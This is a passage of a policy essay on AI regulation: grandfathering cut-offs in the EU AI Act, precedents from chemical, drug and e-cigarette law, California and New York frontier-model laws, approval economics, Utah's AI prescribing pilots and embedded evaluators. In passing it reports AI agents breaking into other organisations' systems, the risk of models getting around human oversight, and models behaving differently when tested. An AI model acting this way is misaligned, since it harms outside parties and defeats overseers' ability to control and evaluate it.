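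Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016. It also told the EPA to review old chemicals in order of priority and to have at least 20 full evaluations under way by the end of 2019. About 41,000 chemicals were then in active use. If the EPA finished 20 evaluations every three and a half years, roughly the time the law allows for each, it would need about 7,000 years to evaluate them all. Most probably don't need a full evaluation, but the EPA can't catch up quickly with the ones that do. Apart from the exemption, the 1976 Act was also weak on new chemicals, because companies could often introduce them without submitting safety tests.

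American drug law began with a similar exemption. In 1938, after a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but it exempted drugs already on sale as long as their labels recommended the same uses. Companies sold tablets of colchicine, an old gout remedy, without approval until 2009, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved one. A trial run for that approval found that a much lower dose than the traditional one worked about as well, with fewer side effects. For decades no company had needed to run such a trial. But the approved manufacturer also received exclusive rights, and the price rose from about 9 cents a pill to almost $5.

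In 1962 Congress required proof that drugs worked, and applied the rule to drugs the FDA had approved since 1938 as well as to new ones. Reviewing the older drugs took decades. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, almost a third. A permanent exemption for older drugs would have let companies keep selling them.

The e-cigarette case shows how a regulator can weaken a well-chosen cut-off. The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 required authorisation for products that were not on the market on 15 February 2007, more than two years earlier, so nobody could rush to beat the date. But the FDA didn't apply the law to e-cigarettes until 8 August 2016. It then let companies keep selling the e-cigarettes they already had on the market while they prepared applications. This created a second cut-off, which the FDA announced three months in advance.

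Juul, which had launched in 2015, could therefore stay on sale. The FDA first asked for applications by 2018, then postponed the deadline to 2022. A federal judge ruled in 2019 that the agency had no authority to postpone it, and the deadline became September 2020. Meanwhile, the share of American high-school students who vaped rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019. The FDA rejected Juul's application in June 2022, suspended that decision within weeks, and authorised the product in July 2025.

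Competitors that arrived after August 2016 and companies that modified their existing products legally needed authorisation before selling. The FDA had a reason to be lenient, because some adults had switched from cigarettes to vaping and might have gone back to smoking. That reason supports a short transition better than one lasting years.

### Which existing AI products does the EU exempt?

Article 111 of the EU's AI Act covers products already on the market. Its most generous terms apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the original text, reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 111*, a high-risk system on the market before 2 August 2026 had to comply only if its design changed significantly after that date.

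The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the cut-off to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated these amendments from the rest of the Digital Omnibus and hurried them through so that they would take effect before the original cut-off. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that date.

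The amendments postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months. Article 111 sets no end date for the exemption of private-sector systems, so a stand-alone system released during those months can stay exempt permanently. Each postponement therefore adds more products to the exemption.

A recital, an explanatory passage in the amending regulation, adds that only the first unit has to reach the market before the cut-off. The company can then keep selling units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. So a company could sell one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and thousands afterwards, without assessing any of them under the high-risk rules. The first sale has to be lawful, and the Act's outright prohibitions still apply to old systems. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their release date.

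Whether a system stays exempt depends on what counts as a significant change. A recital in the original Act equates this with a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. But an exempt system never needed a conformity assessment under the Act, so there may be nothing to compare the change with. The Act also does not specify when a series of small updates adds up to a significant change. A company that retrains its system every week could go years without knowing whether the system is still exempt.

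The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but *Article 111* gives providers of models released before that date until 2 August 2027 to comply. The rules require providers to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

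The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this exemption broadly. They treat a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, the main round of training on huge amounts of data. Anything the provider later develops from that run counts as the same model, even after release. A developer could keep improving a model released in July 2025 without losing the extra time, but a new pre-training run would produce a new model. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could disagree.

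When another company modifies the model, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), this threshold never applies to the original developer. The difference favours companies that already have a large model. To partly compensate, the Commission promised special consideration to developers releasing their first model with systemic risk after August 2025.

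The exemption for marking AI-generated content was much shorter. Since 2 August 2026, systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video have had to mark their output in machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission and the Council had wanted six months and the European Parliament three, and that the negotiators settled on four at the last minute.

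### Two releases a month apart

Suppose company A first sells a hiring tool to a private employer on 15 November 2027, and company B first sells an identical tool on 15 December. B has to assess the tool's risks, document it, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before its first sale. A has none of these duties as long as the tool's design stays the same.

If the duties cost €400,000 at the start and €100,000 a year over a five-year product life, B pays €900,000 and A pays nothing. Launching a month early would benefit A even if it cost €800,000 in lost sales and repairs. A could launch that early by testing less.

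Two years later, A develops a more accurate version that counts as a significant change. With three years of sales left, releasing it would cost A €700,000 in compliance. If the new version would add only €500,000 to A's profit before those costs, A earns more by continuing to sell the old one. B has already built its compliance process, so upgrading should cost it less. The exemption has made the better tool unprofitable for A, even though the employer and applicants might have benefited from it.

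If both companies had designed their tools for a public authority, A's exemption would end on 2 August 2030. A would save about €260,000 in yearly costs compared with B, but would only postpone the initial cost of €400,000.

The reward is smaller under the Act's other two exemptions.

| Product | Released a month earlier | Released a month later | Advantage of the earlier release |
|---|---|---|---|
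| Hiring tool for private employers | 15 November 2027: no high-risk duties unless the design changes significantly | 15 December 2027: duties from release | No fixed end |
| General-purpose model | 15 July 2025: duties from 2 August 2027 | 15 August 2025: duties from release, fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Almost two years, but only one in which the Commission can fine the later developer |
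| Image generator | 15 July 2026: marking from 2 December 2026 | 15 August 2026: marking from release | 109 days |

### What can the Commission do now?

The European Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began a year after developers' duties did. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, ask for changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, so fines may not come soon.

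The first difficult case concerns models that companies were still testing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

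The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission says that a model's lifecycle begins with pre-training, and it expects developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that sells access to a model probably can't avoid the Act by also using it internally. It is much less clear whether the Act covers an unreleased model that is being tested.

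*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers want the Commission to follow such requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines.

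### Liability for software released after 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly includes software and AI systems but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or the loss of personal data. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either point when the technical evidence is excessively difficult to obtain or understand.

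Products released before the new directive applies remain under the 1985 directive. Lawyers long disputed whether the 1985 directive covered software, so a chatbot company could benefit considerably from releasing early. Under EU product law, each individual item normally has its own release date, so a copy of a program first supplied in 2027 would fall under the new directive even if the company had sold other copies in 2025. This is much stricter than the AI Act's first-unit rule. It is less clear how it applies to a single model that a company runs on its own servers for millions of customers.

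Under the directive, the manufacturer of a covered product can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety, as long as it still controls the software. The manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that the product was safe on the day of sale.

If a company substantially modifies an older system after 9 December 2026, the modified system should also count as a new product and fall under the new directive. A modification is substantial if product-safety law treats it as substantial or, where that law sets no threshold, if it is an unplanned change to the product's performance, purpose or type that creates or increases a hazard. Companies should still be able to make minor repairs to an older system without changing which law applies.

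### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place most of their duties on the developer, so they reward early release less. Both cover companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and apply their main duties only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, but the governor signed it on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law.

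| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | A large developer must publish one and follow it | Much the same |
| Report on a model | Due by the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Much the same |
| Serious incidents | Developer reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Developer reports within 72 hours |
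| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California did not require a release report for a model released in December 2025. But from January 2026, the model's developer still had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. If the developer later modifies the model substantially, it must also publish a release report.

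SB 53 also covers some risks before release. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. Postponing a launch doesn't avoid these duties. But the law doesn't require the state to approve a model, and its definition of a serious incident leaves out some failures that a regulator would want to hear about.

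The best-known dispute under SB 53 began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and admitted that its wording was ambiguous. No known penalty has resulted. The dispute shows both a strength and a weakness of SB 53, which holds companies to their own promises but also lets them write those promises. New York's law has not taken effect yet, so its enforcement is untested.

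### Have developers timed their releases?

Companies know about the cut-offs. The law firm WSGR, for example, advises developers to confirm which of their models fall under the EU's transition for general-purpose models. But no public document shows that a frontier developer moved a launch to benefit from one of these dates.

The releases around 2 August 2025 suggest that the EU's cut-off mattered little. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. If the exemption had been valuable to them, they could have tried to launch a week earlier. They may have had little to gain, because the Commission couldn't fine anybody for another year and both companies had agreed to its code of practice. Under the Commission's broad definition, a model released in August could even count as an older one if it came from the same pre-training run. The dates are therefore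 good evidence that the companies didn't rush, but weaker evidence that they had no interest in the exemption.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released major models in the last seven weeks of 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Competition explains the timing at least as well as a rush to beat the law does. The companies published safety documents with those models anyway, so the law would not have added much work. Anthropic and OpenAI released more models in early February 2026, after the law had taken effect.

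The EU's high-risk cut-offs reward early release much more, and the first is still a year away. A cluster of launches in November 2027 would suggest that companies were trying to beat the cut-off, but an internal schedule that names it, or a hurried sale of one unit to a friendly customer, would be stronger evidence.

### Why have transitions, and how could they reward haste less?

Some transition period is fair because a company that followed the law when it designed a product can't always meet a new standard immediately, and customers may depend on that product. Under the Commission's guidelines, for instance, a developer doesn't have to retrain an old model or recover information about its data where it can't, as long as it discloses and justifies the omission. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* calls the exemption for older general-purpose models sensible because compliance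 takes significant time and effort.

The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities and assessment systems that companies would need. The Commission proposed starting the duties only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates, Cuatrecasas reports. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but also let them plan launches to fall just before the rules apply. A date that depends on standards would be harder to exploit this way, although companies help write those standards and could benefit from finishing them late.

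Legislatures can also postpone start dates. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) records that Colorado enacted a law against discrimination by high-risk AI in May 2024 but later delayed it until at least June 2026. If companies expect another delay, those that prepare on time pay for compliance before their competitors do.

The lack of standards is a good reason to delay the duties, but not to permanently exempt everything released in the meantime. Once the standards exist, legislators can require old systems to meet them after a reasonable period. The AI Act already does this for systems intended for public authorities. If the Act gave private hiring tools the same 2030 deadline, company A would still have more than two and a half years to adapt, and most of its €900,000 advantage would disappear.

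Short transition periods reduce the reward for early release. A developer that released an image generator early could avoid the marking duty for at most four months, which is hardly worth rushing a product for. Legislators can also apply duties to products that remain in use, as Congress did when it made companies prove that drugs they were already selling worked. Such duties suit AI services particularly well because developers can change the services after release.

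If a law places duties on the company rather than on each model, regulators don't have to decide whether an update has created a new model. This works for incident reports, safety frameworks and security, which concern how the company operates. These duties can't fully replace tests of each model, because a new model may be dangerous even if the company's earlier ones were safe.

Where an exemption for old products is unavoidable, legislators can set its cut-off on the day they introduce the bill, or earlier, as the Tobacco Control Act did. Companies then can't rush out products to qualify, because the date has already passed. The new duties still begin only after the law takes effect, so this doesn't punish anybody for past conduct. A product should also keep its exemption after a genuine safety repair, or the company will have a reason to leave a known fault unfixed.

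## Which safety duties should apply before an AI system is released?

A safety duty's start date determines which products it covers. Legislators also have to decide how much a developer must do before a launch, and whether anyone can block it.

### From notice to licence

The lightest duty is notice, where a developer tells a regulator what it plans to release and when. Publishing a safety plan is a heavier duty, and required testing is heavier still. Under outside evaluation, someone who doesn't work for the developer assesses the system. With provisional permission, a regulator allows a limited launch and lifts the limits in stages. A licensing requirement keeps the product off the market until the regulator approves it.

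| Duty | What it can prevent | Who judges safety | Cost of a wrong judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Officials first hearing of a product after its launch | Nobody, unless the regulator reacts in time | A dangerous product launches on schedule |
| Published safety plan | A developer having no plan, or quietly abandoning it | The developer, though outsiders can compare its conduct with the plan | A weak plan reassures people wrongly |
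| Required testing | Launches with dangers that known tests would find | The developer, using tests that others may have chosen | The tests miss a danger, or delay a harmless product |
| Outside evaluation | A developer overlooking or hiding bad results | An evaluator with access to the model | A poorly informed evaluator lends credibility to a dangerous product |
| Provisional permission | Common failures reaching large numbers of people | A regulator, using results from the limited launch | Early users suffer harm, or rare failures appear after the limits end |
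| Licence | Launches of products whose makers can't show that they are safe | A regulator | People go without a useful product, perhaps for years, or trust a bad one |

Under the first four duties, a developer that has done what the law requires can launch even if no official has read its documents, but under the last two it has to wait for the regulator's decision. Regulatory lag then means lost sales, so the developer has a reason to want a quick and well-staffed regulator. American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers since 1992, in return for faster decisions. But slow licensing also harms the public, and people who would have benefited from a delayed product seldom find out.

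California and New York require plans and reports from frontier developers, and the EU also requires them to test models with systemic risk. These laws generally don't make developers wait for permission to release a frontier model.

### When does permission work better than a fine?

Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2011), in *Incentives to innovate and social harm*, compare four policies: no rules, fines after harm, lenient authorisation and strict authorisation. Under lenient authorisation, a firm can sell a product unless tests show it is harmful. Under strict authorisation, it can sell the product only if tests show it is beneficial. The two kinds of authorisation have different results only when the tests are inconclusive.

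Suppose a good product adds 10 to social welfare, a bad one subtracts 20, and an investigation has a 60% chance of revealing which kind a product is. Expected welfare then depends on how likely the product is to be bad.

| Chance that the product is bad | No rules | Lenient authorisation | Strict authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 50% | −5 | 1 | 3 |

Strict authorisation is better once the chance of a bad product passes one in three. If a bad product subtracted 2,000 instead of 20, strict authorisation would be better once that chance passed 0.5%. An unlikely disaster can therefore justify a strict rule if it is large enough.

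These figures don't include the effect on research. At a 50% risk, a firm could sell 70% of its inventions under the lenient rule but only 30% under the strict one, so it would invest less in research under the strict rule. Where firms already do too little research, this is a reason to keep the lenient rule at somewhat higher risks.

Fines work better than either kind of authorisation if they can be as large as necessary, because a regulator can match a fine to the harm but can only grant or refuse permission. But a firm can't pay more than it owns. In the model, the most harmful uses of an invention are also the most profitable, so a firm may go ahead even if it expects to pay the maximum. Immordino and colleagues conclude that strict authorisation is the best policy when fines are limited in this way and harm is likely enough. This is a good argument for requiring permission where an AI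 system could do more damage than its developer could pay for.

The model assumes that an investigation is as likely to find evidence before a launch as after it. This assumption favours authorisation, because ordinary use often reveals problems that tests miss. The model also leaves out the years a firm can spend appealing against a fine, and this omission favours fines.

### How much proof should a regulator demand?

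A regulator that requires approval must also decide how sure to be before granting it. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) model this as a choice of three cut-offs. A firm pays to test a product it can't yet sell, and each result changes q, the probability that the product is good. The firm abandons the product if q falls to one cut-off, and the regulator approves it if q rises to another. After launch, q keeps changing as people learn more about the product, and the regulator withdraws it if q falls to the third cut-off.

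In the best plan, the withdrawal cut-off is no higher than the approval cut-off, so a product can stay on the market with evidence that would have been too weak for approval.

Early approval is much more attractive when a product can be withdrawn later. Suppose a good product adds 10 a year for ten years and a bad one subtracts 30 a year. If the regulator would recognise a bad product after one year and could withdraw it at no cost, approval is worthwhile once q, the probability that the product is good, exceeds 23%. If nobody could withdraw the product, q would have to exceed 75%.

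Henry and colleagues' case for lenient approval rests on a version of the chilling effect. A firm that pays for all the testing may give up too early on a product such as a vaccine, which also benefits people who never pay the firm. The regulator can encourage the firm to continue by making approval easier and withdrawal rarer, and by shielding it from liability. When few of the benefits go to people who don't pay, the firm instead persists too long with doubtful products, and the threat of liability is useful. "Lenient" here means easier than the standard the regulator would choose if it did the testing itself, so a lenient standard can still be demanding.

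They cite aviation as evidence that regulators do behave leniently. The Boeing 737 MAX took 394 days from its first flight to certification, and a 2015 audit found that one manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. But two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, so aviation is a poor example to use in favor of leniency.

The argument suits a useful AI service that its developer can switch off, such as a diagnostic tool, but it fits open-weight models poorly because the basic version of the theory assumes that withdrawal costs nothing. The theory also assumes that all test results become public, which is far from true of frontier AI.

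### Slower adoption when harm may be irreversible

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that any part of the economy can adopt and that may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster happens, some sectors that use the technology can't switch back. In a simple version of their model, a sector should adopt the technology when:

Qₙ − Qₒ > μ × λ × η × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1) × Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

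The left side is the immediate gain from replacing the old technology, which produces Qₒ, with the new one, which produces Qₙ. On the right, μ is the probability that the new technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The bracketed term is the long-run loss if the sector couldn't switch back. It depends on the growth rates gₒ and gₙ, the discount rate ρ, and the yearly damage δ, measured as a multiple of the new technology's output.

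In the example below, how long a sector should wait before adopting a new technology depends more on the chance that it cannot switch back than on the size of the damage. Suppose the new technology starts 10% more productive than the old one and its productivity grows by 2% a year instead of 1%, with a discount rate of 5%. There is a 20% chance that it is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives at a rate of 10% a year, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. A sector should wait about 12 years if the damage would be twice its output, and about 20 years if it would be five times its output. If the chance of being unable to switch back were only 5%, the first sector should adopt the technology immediately and the second after about three years.

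Waiting helps because each year without a disaster lowers the estimate of μ. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that, after an initial period, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly if its damage would be large, because growth makes any eventual disaster worse, while a short delay gives up little compared with the benefits still to come.

The weak point of Acemoglu and Lensman's model is its assumption, made mostly for simplicity, that the risk becomes clearer at the same speed however few people use the technology. Altman's argument for gradual release assumes that people learn by using the technology. If he is right, they would learn much less under a complete ban than from a limited launch in low-risk sectors.

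Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring a new technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low. This is practical for a hiring tool or a medical device. But a general-purpose model can be used in every sector from the day it is released, so a regulator would have to rely on the developer and its customers to keep it out of the most dangerous ones.

### Why competition makes developers' advice less useful

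A regulator judging a new technology usually knows less about it than the firms building it. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) shows why asking several competing firms may not help. In the paper's model, one firm will win the whole market. Every firm knows how good all the new products are, but the regulator hears only the firms' recommendations.

Companies trying to enter the market earn nothing if the regulator rejects the innovation, so they recommend approval whenever they would win, even if the product is harmful. The regulator therefore learns little from them. The market leader's advice is more informative because it has current earnings to lose. But it recommends approval only if it would win the new market and earn more than it does now.

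If all firms have equal chances, the leader wins half the time with two firms and a tenth of the time with ten. When the leader doesn't recommend approval, the regulator can't tell whether the innovation is bad or a rival would have won. More competitors make a very good product more likely, but they also make the regulator less likely to approve one.

Callander and Li give FM radio as an example. In the 1930s the dominant company, RCA, told the American regulator that FM would interfere with AM stations and television. The regulator couldn't test these claims and restricted FM, which delayed its spread by well over a decade. RCA later captured much of the benefit.

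Proposed partial remedies include delaying competition, so that the leader has less to fear from approval, and allowing takeovers. Giving a large AI developer a temporary monopoly would be a serious drawback, even if it led to more honest advice. AI also differs from the model because several leading developers already sell frontier systems and profit from new releases, so a regulator may hear mostly enthusiasm.

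The theory doesn't apply where firms can provide hard evidence or where small experiments are possible. A regulator can therefore avoid much of the problem by requiring tests that outsiders can repeat, which is the best theoretical reason for outside evaluation.

### What could AI regulation borrow from drug approval?

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must get the FDA to clear its plans before testing the drug on people. It then usually runs three rounds of increasingly large trials. Before the decisive trials, it chooses an endpoint, a measurable result that will count as success, such as survival after five years. The FDA then approves the drug for a particular use or refuses. Henry and colleagues put the average time from preclinical testing to approval at 12 years.

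The FDA's power to refuse applications limited the harm in the United States from thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the application for thalidomide incomplete and kept asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in Europe and elsewhere, but only 17 cases were reported in the United States. Some of those occurred because the company had already given the drug to about 20,000 Americans in what it called trials. In 1962 Congress ended automatic clearance and tightened the rules on testing drugs on people.

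*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, examines whether approval regulation would suit frontier models and finds several problems with applying it to them. Regulators would struggle to define the product, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms. Risks can spread beyond the original user, and many different companies take part in building and using a model. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval, and they argue that regulators could overcome some of these problems by learning from other AI rules and from better tests.

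Regulators can also approve an AI product for a defined use if it has one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report in favour of approval for frontier AI, notes that the FDA had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI. A device that reads X-rays has one use, but a general-purpose model has thousands, including some that its developer did not foresee.

Endpoints are harder to define for AI. Doctors can agree on what counts as surviving for five years, but developers have no comparable measure of whether a model will stay under human control. Unlike a tumour, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Even good endpoints miss harms that depend on how society uses a product. Callander and Li point out that the painkiller OxyContin passed its clinical trials before it contributed to an epidemic of addiction.

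Of the powers drug regulators have, the power to refuse approval carries over best to AI. A regulator with that power can also demand missing data, as Frances Kelsey did when she reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, but it needs staff who understand the data. *Certified Safe* recommends a series of preparations before approval rules apply to frontier models.

Drug approval has also held back new drugs. Immordino and colleagues cite evidence that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain over the 1960s. The British decline suggests that the 1962 law caused only part of the American one. Some of the missing drugs would probably have been useless, like many of the older products the FDA reviewed.

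### The case for waiting

Legislators who do nothing this year can still act next year, when they will know more. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, compares this to a real option in finance, the right to make an investment later without having to make it now. He adds that AI would not go ungoverned in the meantime, since more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on it.

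Acting early can also leave society with a bad rule. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that statutes are hard to remove because companies build their businesses around them. California's fire-safety rule for furniture became a national standard and filled homes with potentially toxic flame retardants. Dickinson and Frazier expect thresholds based on training compute to become outdated too, as ordinary models exceed levels that legislators set for exceptional ones. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds that large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. He prefers general law, such as negligence and defamation, which judges can adapt case by case.

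Early rules may hurt small firms most, since a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, warn that badly designed rules entrench existing companies, and that the GDPR seems to have shifted firms away from radical innovation. Amazon and Microsoft were among their project's supporters, but Meyers and de Streel don't favour general deregulation. They advise scepticism when large companies call for fewer rules and younger ones disagree.

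The option to regulate later is valuable only while regulation can still prevent most of the harm. Suppose a rule costs society 10, and without it there is a 20% chance that the technology will do harm worth 100. If legislators wait until they know whether the technology is harmful, they adopt the rule only if it is. The expected cost of waiting is then 2 for the rule, plus 20 times the share of the harm that has become unavoidable. This is less than the 10 it costs to act now if that share is below 40%. If the harm would be worth 1,000, the limit falls to 4%.

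Waiting to regulate also helps only if legislators eventually act. American legislators learned a good deal about social media while they waited, but still passed no general federal safety duty for it. A company can spend those same years gaining users and hiring lobbyists, which makes it harder to regulate later.

Dickinson and Frazier say that legislators are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, but they support this mainly with examples. The old chemical and e-cigarette laws are examples of harmful delay. Neither set of examples is a fair sample of technology laws.

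They describe a partial remedy for their own worry about permanent mistakes. A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless legislators renew it, and a required review checks whether the rule worked. They also suggest sunrise clauses, which postpone a rule until the regulator can enforce it. These are riskier because a company that benefits from delay may try to keep the regulator unprepared.

The case for waiting is strongest for licences and detailed technical rules. It is much weaker for requiring developers to give notice, report incidents and give evaluators access, because these duties are relatively easy to repeal and produce the information that legislators are supposedly waiting for. Legislators can also use revenue thresholds to spare small firms, as California and New York did.

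### Utah's trial of AI prescribing

Utah is trying provisional permission, a compromise between waiting and licensing, in medicine. State legislators have authorised its AI office to draft "mitigation agreements" that waive certain rules for a company, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In one pilot under such an agreement, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit.

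In Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't treat severe acne, and that the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

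A trial of this size can find common errors but not rare ones. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in 20, physicians would almost certainly see at least one in the first 100 patients. If it did so with one in 1,000, they would have about a 10% chance of seeing one in the first 100, and about 45% by the end of the second stage, after 600. Even if they saw no serious mistakes in 600 patients, the true rate could still be about one in 200. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, where doctors can usually correct a mistake, but not for a drug that can kill.

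Utah seems to have learned from an earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the system's decisions before they take effect for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state's medical board objected that the system would authorise refills without enough oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal, and promised to involve the board more in future pilots. Nolla worked with the board before its launch.

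The Utah office that supervises these pilots also exists to help AI companies get past regulatory obstacles, so it may be slow to end one. Utah can also waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission first.

A frontier developer could release a model in similar stages, at first limiting it to a small group of vetted users or withholding its access to the internet and other tools. But nobody can check every answer from a general-purpose model as a doctor checks a prescription, so reviewers would depend much more on sampling and automated monitoring.

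### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have recently gained much better access to frontier models. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to the most capable models it had internally and to those models' unedited reasoning.

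Anthropic went further in October by giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six of them now have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

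METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redaction matters. It examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible reason, and METR was free to disclose the redactions and which conclusions depended on them. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation.

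A regulator with a legal right of access could read the redacted parts without publishing them. This would protect commercial secrets while still giving someone outside the company and its chosen evaluator a chance to disagree.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors act for the government and can order a bank to change what it does. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR holds. METR has acknowledged the ties. It can't force Anthropic to do anything, but its reports can still embarrass the company or alert legislators.

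Voluntary access also leaves out the developers that most need scrutiny, since a careless company can decline. When a company does grant access, an evaluator that wants to keep it may hesitate to publish harsh findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the companies they assess, but somebody still has to pay them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system of funding, and says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI.

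The voluntary phase is still useful. Nobody has yet set standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and a law written before anyone had tried such evaluations would probably have got the details wrong. Legislators can now copy what works and make it compulsory. Every large developer could pay fees into a common fund, so that no company pays its own evaluator.

### When should the duties begin?

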